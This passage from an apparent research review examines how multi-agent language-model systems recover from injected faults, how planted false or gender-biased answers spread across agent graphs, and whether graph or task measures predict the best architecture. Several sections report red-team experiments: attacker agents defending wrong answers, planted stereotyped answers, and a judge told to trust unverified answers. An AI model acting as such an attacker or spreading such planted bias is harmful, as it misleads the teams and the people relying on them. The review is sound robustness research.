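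An agent's ability to recover from a fault can change while the workflow's structure stays fixed. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested a chain of four agents on 120 hard arithmetic problems. Normally only the first agent saw the problem, and each later agent saw only the message from the agent before it. They put a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's message, then varied how many of the later agents could also read the original problem. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault was 21% when none of the later agents could read it, 53% when only the second agent could, and 60% when all three could. Showing the problem to only the second agent added about 60 tokens to a run of roughly 920.

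Across four models, showing the problem to all the later agents raised accuracy under the fault by 23 to 39 points. Most of this gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the problem's words with blanks, so the longer prompt does not explain it. Once the later agents could read the problem, also giving them every earlier message, including the faulty one, made no detectable difference with three models and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points with the fourth.

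The same experiment helps explain why Huang and colleagues' Inspector, the extra agent that checks messages, worked so well. According to Bu and colleagues, it received the chat history and so could see the problem. In Bu and colleagues' chain, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector that could read the problem than with one that could not. With two of the models, the inspector that could not read the problem changed no results. With the other two, it lowered a fault-free chain's accuracy by 19 and 13 points, presumably by "correcting" messages that were right.

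A system can also replace the faulty agent. *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) presents a system that can organize the same agents as a star, a chain or a mesh and that replaces an agent when it fails. The paper compares it with three existing systems, a star, a chain and a tree, on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia pages. In one test, where at least one agent crashed during every question, all three versions of PANDA finished every question and the existing systems finished none.

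In another test, one agent stayed online but always returned an irrelevant search result. Either all the agents could search the full set of pages, or they were split into two groups that each had half of it. The scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Score | All pages, no fault | All pages, faulty agent | Half the pages each, no fault | Half the pages each, faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
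| Magentic-One (star) | 48.5 | 52.3 | 30.0 | 6.8 |
| AgentNet (chain) | 77.3 | 1.6 | 51.4 | 27.5 |
| Internet of Agents (tree) | 81.3 | 27.3 | 68.1 | 12.5 |
| PANDA, star | 74.1 | 71.2 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| PANDA, chain | 75.5 | 69.3 | 53.2 | 62.9 |
| PANDA, mesh | 79.4 | 78.9 | 65.9 | 66.1 |

One chain lost 76 points when every agent had all the pages, and another lost 6. Magentic-One, a star, lost nothing in that condition but lost 23 points when each agent had half the pages. Laws and Nita-Rotaru attribute this difference to redundancy, because with full access any working agent could find what the faulty one missed. The comparison is rough because the fault-free scores come from a separate test in which the systems handled five questions at once. That may be why some scores rise when a fault is present, but the differences of 50 points or more are too large to dismiss for this reason.

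### Other comparisons of whole systems

Like Huang and colleagues, two other fault-injection projects compare structures only by comparing complete systems. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 kinds of fault into MetaGPT, CAMEL and Table-Critic, a system in which a judge sends faulty answers back for revision. When the fault made a plan impossible to carry out, MetaGPT still solved as few as 44% of the tasks it had originally solved, while Table-Critic still solved more than 89% of its own. They conclude that closed loops protect systems from faults that ruin linear ones.

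The closed loop is a reasonable explanation, but the systems differed in benchmark as well as structure. MetaGPT wrote programs, Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and CAMEL shopped online. The paper also describes MetaGPT as both hierarchical and linear, so its category is unclear. MetaGPT was not always the weakest system, either. When a message left out critical information, it still solved more than 90% of its tasks, while CAMEL solved about 67%. Jia and colleagues credit MetaGPT's shared message pool, where later agents could look up the missing details. Bu and colleagues point out that nobody had tested this explanation by changing the agents' access to the information.

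A fault in Table-Critic's judge produced the largest difference between models. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust every answer without verifying it, then introduced errors into the answers. The loop and its label were the same for both models, but the system solved 71% of its tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 6% with GPT-5. The DeepSeek-V3 judge apparently often ignored the instruction, while GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly.

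Gou Tan and colleagues built AgentChaos, a 2026 tool that corrupts the responses an agent gets from its language model. The faults include server errors, empty responses and responses cut off partway. The project's page lists the average loss on HumanEval for four systems and four models.

| Points lost | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
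| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (evolutionary) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

Only MapCoder's last place is the same across models, although the page describes the whole ranking as identical. The order of the other three systems varies, and MAD ranks first with at least one model and third with at least one other. MAD is one of the two systems that Huang and colleagues called hierarchical, and here it has no consistent lead over an AutoGen conversation. However, Huang and colleagues made one agent wrong, while AgentChaos disrupts calls to the model, so a system's error handling may matter as much as its structure. When every call failed, the gap between the architectures disappeared.

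MapCoder's results fit the common finding that chains are fragile, but a single pipeline cannot show whether the cause is the sequence or something else about MapCoder. PANDA's chain lost little with a faulty agent, which gives reason to suspect that missing repairs cause much of the fragility.

### One explanation for two rankings

The two opposite rankings of flat and hierarchical systems are compatible if surviving a fault depends on whether an undamaged version of the work can reach the deciding agent and that agent uses it. MAD's second debater supplied such a version, and so did the direct channel in Zhou and colleagues' flat workflow. Their hierarchical workflow had only one worker and one reply, so the supervisor had no other version to use. The flat CAMEL and the hierarchical AgentVerse had much the same problem, because only one agent in each wrote the code.

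The relative importance of redundancy and checking depends on the fault. A missing message is easy to notice, so a second copy is often enough. When evidence is corrupted, the decision agent has two versions and must pick one, which may be why the flat workflow's lead shrank from about 66 points to about 42. Redundancy can also hide a lack of checking. In one of Zhou and colleagues' follow-up tests, the flat workflow completed every faulted run, but in 97% of them at least one agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

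The extra channel also did little to prevent silent failures, which gave no immediate warning. These occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat runs, and most involved messages that were incomplete or wrong but still readable. Of the failures caused by missing content, 76% were silent, but none of those caused by a lost evidence message were.

The two rankings are weak evidence for this explanation, because it was easy to find a feature that fit both after seeing the results. Bu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, because they changed only what later agents could read, and accuracy changed with it. A direct test, which none of these studies ran, would compare a supervisor with one worker to a supervisor with three, on the same tasks and with the same faults. If the explanation is right, most of the flat workflow's advantage should disappear when the supervisor with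 three workers gives them all the same job.

Even if it is right, the explanation covers only some failures. Extra copies offer no protection when the original request is wrong, when every copy comes from the same mistaken source, or when the deciding agent is faulty. The explanation also reveals little about deception, because a lost message cannot persuade anyone, whereas each additional channel can carry a biased answer, like those Chataigner and colleagues planted, to another agent.

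## How false and biased information spreads, and whether graph measures predict it

An agent that believes a false message may repeat it to others. Researchers who study how diseases and rumors spread usually describe a network with numbers instead of labels. If those numbers also predicted how false messages spread among language-model agents, a developer could estimate a system's risk from its graph before running it.

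### Measures of position and connection

Suppose five agents have two-way channels between A and B, A and C, B and C, C and D, and D and E. The graph is a triangle with a tail, and none of the usual labels fits it.

| Agent | Degree | Average path length | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.82 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.82 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
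| D | 2 | 1.50 | 3 | 0.57 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.26 | – |

- Degree is the number of channels an agent has.
- Path length is the smallest number of channels between two agents. The table gives each agent's average distance to the others.
- Betweenness is the number of pairs of other agents whose shortest route runs through the agent.
- Eigenvector centrality is high for agents whose neighbors also score high. Each agent's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbors' scores, and the table sets the highest score to 1.
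- Clustering is the share of an agent's pairs of neighbors that have a channel between them.

These measures can rank the importance of agents differently. A false message from the triangle can reach E only through D, so D has higher betweenness than A. But D has lower eigenvector centrality than A, because one of D's two neighbors is E, whose only neighbor is D.

The spectral radius describes the whole graph. Suppose every agent starts with the number 1 and, in each round, replaces its number with the sum of its neighbors' numbers. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the total grows per round in the long run. It is 2.21 for the triangle with a tail. With five agents, it is 4 for a fully connected graph, 2 for a star and about 1.73 for a two-way chain. It is 0 for a one-way chain, because the first agent has no one to read and all the numbers become 0 after five rounds.

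### Contagion and averaging

In a contagion model, every message from a mistaken agent is a separate chance to convince its reader. *From Spark to Fire* uses *β* for the chance that one mistaken neighbor convinces an agent in a round, and *δ* for the chance that a mistaken agent drops the error. While few agents are mistaken, their number grows if

$$\beta\rho > \delta$$

where *ρ* is the spectral radius. If *β* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.5, the left side is 0.8 for five fully connected agents, 0.4 for a star and 0.35 for a chain. The error therefore spreads in the fully connected team and dies out in the other two.

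In an averaging model, each agent instead replaces its belief with an average of its own and its neighbors' beliefs. Morris DeGroot published the standard version in 1974. If all the beliefs count equally, a false message has less influence on an agent that has more neighbors. A fully connected agent with four neighbors gives each message a weight of one fifth, while an agent at the edge of a star, whose only neighbor is the center, gives the center's message a weight of one half.

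| Five agents | Fully connected | Star | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| Average weight of one message | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Largest share any one agent has in the final consensus | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The first two rows rank the graphs in opposite orders. The fully connected graph is the most dangerous by the contagion measure and the safest by the weight of a single message. The last row shows that an agent's position also matters, since the center of a star has far more influence on the eventual consensus than any agent in a chain.

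In the averaging model, an agent that starts out wrong but then averages like the rest shifts the consensus only in proportion to its weight. If it instead repeats the same wrong answer forever, all the other agents in a connected graph eventually converge to that answer, and the graph affects only how long this takes.

### What agents do with one more false message

Experiments disagree about dilution. *From Spark to Fire* estimated *β* by fitting the contagion model to the observed spread of a planted error. The estimate was 0.92 in a layered chain, 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh, so a single message was least persuasive in the mesh, as averaging predicts. The error still reached 98% of the agents in the mesh, compared with 92% in the chain. If each of four mistaken neighbors has a 37% chance of convincing an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

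$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^4 = 0.84$$

A mesh may therefore protect an agent well against one mistaken neighbor but poorly against four. But these estimates describe spread that has already happened. Because *β* differed for each graph, a developer could not have calculated the risk from the spectral radius alone.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, found no dilution. They planted a false claim among six grok-4.3 agents, each of which had two, four or five neighbors. In all three graphs, a third of the agents that heard the claim first-hand adopted it, so the average number of first converts rose from 0.67 with two neighbors to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. On the 12 tasks run to the end, 20% of the other agents accepted the claim in the two-neighbor ring, and 33% did in both denser graphs. This increase fits the contagion model, but going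 from four neighbors to five did not change the final spread.

Niu and colleagues also calculate when extra channels are worth the risk. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbors for a majority vote of independent answers to be right 90% of the time. If agents accept a third of the false claims they hear, errors start to grow once each agent has more than 25 neighbors, at the assumed channel strength. Any number from 16 to 24 meets both goals. If agents accept two thirds, the limit falls to about 12, below the 16 needed for accuracy, so no number of neighbors works. They also prove that if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its recipients, density has no effect on whether an error starts to grow. Predicting whether an error will grow therefore requires information that isn't in the graph, namely how persuasive a message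 is and whether extra recipients weaken it.

In *Colosseum* (2026), several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague's availability while a group scheduled meetings. Belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of attackers on most of the complete, chain, star and random graphs tested. The quality of the group's schedule changed less, so an agent can believe a false claim without ruining the team's work.

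### A persistent attacker

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early experiment on graph structure and misinformation, and a revised version with more results appeared in 2025. Six GPT-4o-mini agents answered a question, then read their neighbors' answers and revised their own for ten rounds. One or two of them had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout.

The graph called a star is probably a hub whose outer agents also form a ring. Its reported efficiency, the average of one divided by the distance between each pair of agents, is 0.833, which fits a hub with a ring. A plain star of six agents would have an efficiency of 0.667.

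The table compares their results with both models. The averaging row gives the calculated average belief in the false answer after ten rounds, with one attacker that never changes its answer. As in the experiment, the attacker is at the end of the chain, the root of the tree or the hub. The other rows show how many points of accuracy the honest agents lost compared with a team without attackers.

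| | Chain | Ring | Tree | Hub with ring | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 3.45 | 5.00 |
| Belief in the averaging model | 33% | 64% | 74% | 94% | 84% |
| Facts, one attacker | 9.5 | 13.7 | 17.6 | 26.1 | 13.1 |
| Facts, two attackers | 12.3 | 20.1 | 29.2 | 35.9 | 35.0 |
| Common sense, one attacker | 0.4 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Common sense, two attackers | 2.2 | 9.0 | 20.7 | 27.7 | 22.9 |
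| Arithmetic, one attacker | 3.9 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Arithmetic, two attackers | 4.9 | 9.1 | 19.5 | 16.2 | 15.9 |

On facts and common sense, the averaging model ranks all five graphs correctly in three of the four rows. In the fourth, only the fully connected graph is out of place. The spectral radius does worse because it always ranks the fully connected graph as the most vulnerable and the ring as more vulnerable than the tree. This is encouraging for the averaging model, but the comparison covers only five graphs and was made after the results were known, and the calculation uses one attacker instead of two.

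Neither model predicts the losses on arithmetic. With one attacker, the five losses differ by only 1.4 points, and with two, the tree does worst. An agent can check a calculation itself, so it may pay less attention to how many neighbors disagree.

A more central attacker ought to do more damage, so eigenvector centrality should correlate negatively with final accuracy. Yu and colleagues found an average rank correlation of −0.57, but gave it as one reason for concluding that standard graph measures do not reflect safety. The correlation was −0.90 on facts and common sense, where only a tie between two graphs kept it from being perfect, and 0.10 on arithmetic.

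Centrality predicted accuracy poorly when the attacker moved within a graph, which is a better test than comparing different graphs. On the common-sense questions, an attacker in the second position of the chain is nearly twice as central as one at the end, but final accuracy was slightly higher with the attacker in the second position (67.5%) than at the end (65.4%). Moving the attacker from the hub to the edge raised accuracy only from 53.5% to 55.5%, still the lowest of any graph. Centrality may have ranked the graphs well because it happened to vary with some other difference between them.

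Distance from the attacker is also an unclear guide to safety. The abstract of the 2024 version says networks are safer when agents are farther from the attacker, but its discussion says they are safer when agents are closer. The 2025 version makes neither claim and recommends sparse connections and small teams.

The choice of model made a larger difference than the graph. With Claude 3 Haiku, final accuracy on facts was 28.6% in the chain, its safest graph, and 9.4% in the hub graph. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was 66.8% even in the most vulnerable graph. When the attacker instead defended stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini agents rejected them at least 99.8% of the time in every graph. The rejection rate of Llama-3.1-70B agents fell from about 96% to about 70% in all three graphs tested.

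### A single biased answer

In a November 2026 study by Chataigner and colleagues, five copies of one model read a person's profile and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would return to the hospital within 30 days. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 people, balanced by gender and outcome. The researchers replaced an agent's answer in one round and let that agent answer normally afterward. The planted answers depended only on the person's gender and gave a stereotype as the reason.

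They compared each run with a matching run without planted answers and counted the decisions that differed. This measures influence rather than accuracy, because a biased answer can be correct by luck. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three datasets. Its third column shows whether the affected agents had given their own answer before they could read a planted one.

| Planted answer | Whose decisions | Had answered before | Decisions changed |
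|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, first agent | Second agent | No | about 25% |
| Chain, second agent | Third agent | No | 32% |
| Star, center | Outer agents | No | about 27% |
| Star, one to three outer agents | Center | Yes | almost none |
| Star, all four outer agents | Center | Yes | about 13.5% |
| Ring, last agent | First agent | Yes | about 14% |
| Ring, next-to-last agent | First agent | Yes | 28% |
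| Fully connected, four of five agents | All agents | Yes, except those replaced at the start | 12% |
| Mesh, four of five agents | All agents | Yes, except those replaced at the start | 10% |

The chain and the ring diverged most, while the fully connected graph and the mesh, which decide by vote, diverged least. In one mesh test, planted answers changed 10% of individual decisions but only 5% of the team's, so voting roughly halved the effect. But individual agents in these graphs were harder to sway than agents in a chain even before the vote, so voting does not explain the whole difference.

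Dilution is probably one reason, since a single planted answer is the only message that the next agent in a chain reads, but one of four that an agent reads in a fully connected team. It cannot be the only reason, because the center of the star changed only 13.5% of its decisions when all four of its messages were biased, about half as many as an outer agent that read one biased message from the center. Unlike the outer agent, the center had already made its own decision. In most of the results, agents with an earlier answer were harder to influence, and Chataigner and colleagues suggest independent first decisions as a safeguard.

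The 28% in the ring is an exception, where the biased answer reached the first agent in another agent's words. Chataigner and colleagues think such a paraphrase may be harder to recognize than the original stereotype. Letting the agents in a chain answer once before they read anything would test how much of the chain's weakness comes from the schedule.

These results seem to contradict those of Yu and colleagues, whose chain was the safest graph on facts and common sense, but the two chains have little in common. In Yu and colleagues' chain, messages travel both ways, every agent answers before reading the others' messages, and the attacker sits at one end, where only one agent can read what it sends. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, messages travel one way, toward the agent that decides, and no agent answers before reading. Fewer agents in this chain have to accept a planted answer before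 it can change the result.

The two studies agree more closely about central agents. In the star network, a biased answer from the center changed more decisions than one from the edge, for every model Chataigner and colleagues tested. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that Gemini-3.5-Flash agents had formed themselves. False statements from central agents spread faster and further than those from the edge, which often stayed there. A reliable agent at the center also spread correct information more effectively, so centrality measures an agent's influence, which is harmful only if the agent is wrong.

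### Four ways to respond to bias

A changed decision does not always move toward the planted bias. Chataigner and colleagues describe four patterns:

- Insensitive: few decisions change. Gemma-4-26B behaved this way in the fully connected graph and the mesh.
- Sensitive but undirected: many decisions change, but about as many move away from the bias as toward it. Gemma-4-12B did this in the chain and the ring.
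- Bias-adopting: decisions change toward the bias, as they did with Qwen3-8B.
- Bias-counteracting: decisions change away from the bias. Gemma-4-26B did this in the chain and the ring.

Contagion and averaging models both assume that readers move toward the view in a message, so neither covers the second or fourth pattern. Gemma-4-26B appears under two patterns, so testing a model in one graph may not show how it behaves in another.

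To check that the stereotype itself had an effect on Qwen3-8B, the researchers also planted answers unrelated to gender. These unexpected answers often changed more of the team's decisions than the biased ones did, but they did not consistently move decisions toward the bias.

The number of decisions that change also depends on the task and on ordinary randomness. Planted answers changed at most 15% of Qwen3-8B's decisions in the chain on the income task, but up to 44% on the hospital task. Some of the other Qwen models changed up to 39% of their hospital decisions between runs with no planted answer, so for those models only a difference above that level is evidence of influence.

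### Predictions from the successor representation

In May 2026, Parks and Alharthi tried to predict a team's behavior from its graph alone. They start with a matrix *P*, in which each row divides an agent's attention equally among its neighbors. From this they calculate the successor representation, a matrix that adds up influence over routes of every length:

$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} = I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \dots$$

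The discount *γ*, here 0.9, gives longer routes less weight. Three measures are calculated from *M*. The spectral radius should predict how much errors accumulate. The spectral gap, the difference between the two largest eigenvalues in absolute size, should predict how fast agents reach agreement. The condition number, the most that *M* can stretch any input divided by the least, should predict how sensitive the result is to changes in the input.

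The experiment tested these predictions on a task in which Qwen2.5-7B had to apply fixed rules 12 times to update a number and two other values. In the chain, one agent did each update. In the star, four agents proposed an answer and a judge produced the final answer. In the mesh, four agents proposed answers, read each other's proposals, revised their own and voted. Each structure ran 100 times.

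| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius of *M* | 1.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Cumulative error | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Spectral gap | 0.00 | 9.23 | 9.00 |
| Change in disagreement (lower is faster agreement) | 0.27 | −1.66 | −3.44 |
| Condition number | 9.95 | 13.00 | 28.61 |
| Sensitivity to a changed input | 238 | 247 | 444 |

The condition number ranks sensitivity correctly. The spectral radius predicts cumulative error in the wrong direction, since the chain has the smallest radius and by far the largest error. Parks and Alharthi call this ranking exactly inverted, although the measure doesn't predict an order for the star and the mesh, which have the same radius. They tie because, when every agent divides its attention among its neighbors, any connected two-way graph has a spectral radius of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 here. This version of the measure can distinguish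 a one-way chain from graphs with loops, but not a star from a mesh.

Three graphs are also too few to establish a ranking, as Parks and Alharthi acknowledge. A measure unrelated to the outcome would put three graphs in the right order by chance one time in six, and at least one of three such measures would do so 42% of the time. The difference in sensitivity between the chain and the mesh is about 10, with a standard error of about 28, so another 100 runs could easily reverse it. The evidence is better for the larger gaps. The star was the most sensitive, and the chain accumulated the most error while being among the least sensitive.

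They attribute the chain's errors to noise. If each agent's update contains an independent random error with variance *σ*², the error in the average of *k* updates has variance *σ*²/*k*, so averaging four agents' updates halves the typical error. The chain uses one agent per step, so its errors should be twice as large as those of the star and the mesh. Its actual errors were 1.77 times the star's and 1.69 times the mesh's.

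Copies of one model may also share errors, which averaging cannot remove. If *c* is the correlation between agents' errors, the predicted ratio becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}}$$

With four agents, the ratio is 2 if they share no errors and 1 if they share them all. The observed ratios imply a correlation between agents' errors of about 0.09 for the star and 0.13 for the mesh. The paper gives 0.06 for the star, which does not follow from its formula. Correlations this low seem plausible for arithmetic mistakes, but they would be surprising on questions about common misconceptions.

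The noise argument explains the results fairly well, but the corrected measure that Parks and Alharthi build from it does not. They multiply the spectral radius by an averaging factor, which is 1 for the chain and about 5 for the mesh, but the chain still comes out lowest. The averaging factor puts the chain last only when it is used alone, and it counts the agents working on the same step, which doesn't require the successor representation.

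The structures also used different amounts of computation. The chain made one model call per step, the star five and the mesh eight. A simple way to separate the effect of the graph from that of averaging would be to keep the chain but have four agents do each update and average their numbers. If Parks and Alharthi's explanation is right, this would cut the error by nearly half.

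## Predicting the best structure from the task

A forecast can use the graph and also facts about the task, such as how well one agent already does it or whether the work splits into separate parts. In the human experiments, knowing whether a task was simple or complex helped somewhat in choosing a network. For language-model agents, some researchers have fitted a formula to past results, and others have trained software to generate a new graph for each question.

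### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They published it in December 2025 with 180 configurations and enlarged it to 260 in 2026. A configuration is one language model working on one benchmark in one of five architectures:

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
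- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three agents and combines their work.
- Decentralized: three agents debate until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs three agents, who can also send each other some messages.

They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every architecture the same tools. The benchmarks were Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst), Workbench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages), PlanCraft (making objects in Minecraft), SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs). The table gives each team's success rate relative to the single agent's. The last two rows average the published scores by model, including scores for Gemini 3 Flash, which is not among the 260 configurations.

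| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | small gain |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% | −3% | −5% | −2% |
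| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | +2% | −19% | −6% | −15% |

The well-known +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. The −70.0% is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%.

In this experiment, the choice between a single agent and a team mattered far more than the choice among the three architectures whose agents communicate. On Finance Agent, those three scored within 3 points of each other and at least 25 points above the single agent. On PlanCraft, they scored within 7 points of each other and at least 22 points below the single agent. Averaged over the first four benchmarks, the decentralized teams scored 47.7% (48.8% when recalculated from the scores by benchmark), the centralized teams 46.3%, the hybrid teams 45.2% and the single agent 46.6%.

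Independent teams averaged only 37.0%, but this may be because their agents didn't vote rather than because they worked independently. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, independent agents that voted performed nearly as well as the best communicating structures.

The budgets were also less equal than "matched" implies. Kim and colleagues set out to equalize total steps, but their settings allow the single agent 10 steps, the decentralized team 27 and the centralized team's workers up to 45. In practice, teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as the single agent. A smaller total budget therefore can't explain the teams' losses on PlanCraft, but a larger one may explain some of their gain on Finance Agent.

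### Work that comes apart

To explain the opposite results on finance and planning, Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs. A single agent made a diorite wall in Minecraft in three turns, by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup was instant and everyone could see the inventory. On a question about a merger, though, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations.

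Suppose three agents can take three steps each. If the task is nine lookups that don't depend on each other, each agent can do three without needing the others' results. But if each of nine steps needs the result of the one before, the first agent reaches its limit after step three and has to explain everything it has done to the second, which later does the same for the third. Dividing the work this way saves no steps and adds two handovers.

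This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues have no measure of decomposability that a developer could calculate in advance. They give each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and suggest that teams help below about 0.40. But teams gained most on Finance Agent and lost most on PlanCraft, and these have nearly the same score (0.407 and 0.419). On SWE-bench Verified, which scores only 0.255, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

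The score is also partly circular. One of its three components is how much performance fell when teams did the task, and the researchers calibrated the total against the teams' observed results. A developer who already had those results would not need the score to predict them.

A task that draws on separate specialties may not divide into separate pieces of work. Choosing a route, for example, requires considering terrain and risk together. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared a single agent that received the whole scenario with a team of agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning, using decisions for a simulated Mars rover. The team had no measurable advantage. It was slower, used many more tokens and was slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

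### What the formula adds

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from a weighted sum of its features. Its most important terms are

$$P = 0.430 + 0.126\,I + 0.166\,t + 0.040\,a + 0.250\,s - 0.236\,sa + \dots$$

Here *I* is the language model's score on a general index of capability, *t* is the logarithm of one plus the number of tools, *a* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and *s* is the single agent's success rate. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The product *sa* lets the effect of adding agents depend on how well a single agent does. Other terms describe coordination, such as how many extra turns a team takes and how similar its agents' outputs are.

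The cross-validated R² is the share of the variation that the formula accounts for in configurations not used to fit it. The table also gives AIC, which penalizes extra terms and is better when lower.

| Features in the formula | Parameters | Cross-validated R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, tools, number of agents | 4 | 0.360 | −238.8 |
| Plus coordination measures | 10 | 0.363 | −243.2 |
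| Plus single agent's success | 11 | 0.358 | −242.0 |
| Plus products of features | 20 | 0.373 | −236.3 |

Sixteen extra parameters raise R² by 0.013. The typical prediction error falls from 80% to 79% of the error from always guessing the average success rate. The full formula has the worst AIC of the four. Replacing the general index with a measure of how well each model works as an agent raises R² to 0.413, an improvement three times as large as that from all the extra parameters.

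One reason for the small improvement is that the coordination measures have a single value for each architecture. Every hybrid configuration has an overhead of 515% and every centralized one 285%, whatever the model or benchmark. Replacing "hybrid" with 515 gives the formula no information that the word didn't already contain. Kim and colleagues wanted to find out whether continuous measures predict performance better than labels, but measures that never vary within a label cannot answer that. (The number of agents also depends only on the architecture, so even the first row contains part of the label.)

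Another problem is that a new architecture's efficiency can't be calculated until someone has run it. Efficiency is an architecture's average success divided by its relative number of turns, which for a hybrid team is 0.452/6.15, or 0.074. The average success is part of what the formula is supposed to predict.

The earlier version, which used four benchmarks, reported a better fit. Its full formula had a cross-validated R² of 0.524, compared with 0.43 for a model with "only architectural labels" and 0.28 for capability alone. The 0.43 is hard to reconcile with the other results. The five architectures' averages have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, while the reported errors imply a standard deviation of about 16 points across individual configurations. When every architecture has the same number of configurations, the label alone can explain only about 6% of the variation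 (4²/16²), and nearly all of that comes from the low scores of independent teams.

That version also described the ranking of architectures as stable across benchmarks, with a Kendall correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. But only three of the ten pairs of architectures rank in the same order on Finance Agent and PlanCraft, which gives a correlation of −0.4 between those two benchmarks.

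### The 45% threshold

The practical rule that came out of the regression is to use a single agent if it already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It follows from the two terms that contain the number of agents, which together equal

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,s)\,a$$

More agents help while the bracket is positive, so the turning point is *s* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. This estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone would let the turning point fall anywhere in a range almost one standard deviation wide.

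We should expect some effect of this kind, since a team has little room to improve on a single agent that succeeds 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that the rule held in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give the same figure if only the best of the four teams is counted in each combination. The best team beat the single agent in all nine combinations where the single agent scored below 45%, and lost to it in six of the other seven.

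This test is biased toward the rule. If all five architectures were equally good, the best of four teams would still beat the single agent about four times in five. Each score also comes from just 20 tasks and can easily be off by 20 points, so a lucky run can push the single agent above the threshold and also make the teams look worse by comparison. Comparing the single agent with the average of the four teams is fairer, and the rule then holds in 13 of the 16 cases. The teams' average was lower in all seven cases where the single agent scored at least 45%, but higher in only six of the nine where it scored less. The rule is therefore more reliable for deciding when to avoid a team than for deciding when to build one.

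The single agent's score is not enough to predict whether a team will do better. Single agents succeeded about 35% of the time on both Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the communicating teams gained 25 to 28 points on Finance Agent and lost 2 to 7 on Terminal-Bench.

Kim and colleagues checked the regression with two stricter methods. The first accounts for the grouping of the 260 configurations by benchmark. Ordinary significance tests treat the configurations as independent, but those on the same benchmark share tasks and tools, so the number of tools takes only six values. The second method corrects for testing 19 effects at once.

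| Effect (p-value) | Ordinary test | Grouped by benchmark | Corrected for 19 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent's success | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Single agent's success × number of agents | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Number of tools | < 0.001 | 0.172 | < 0.001 |
| Efficiency × number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Model capability | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Error amplification × single agent's success | 0.022 | 0.030 | above 0.05 |

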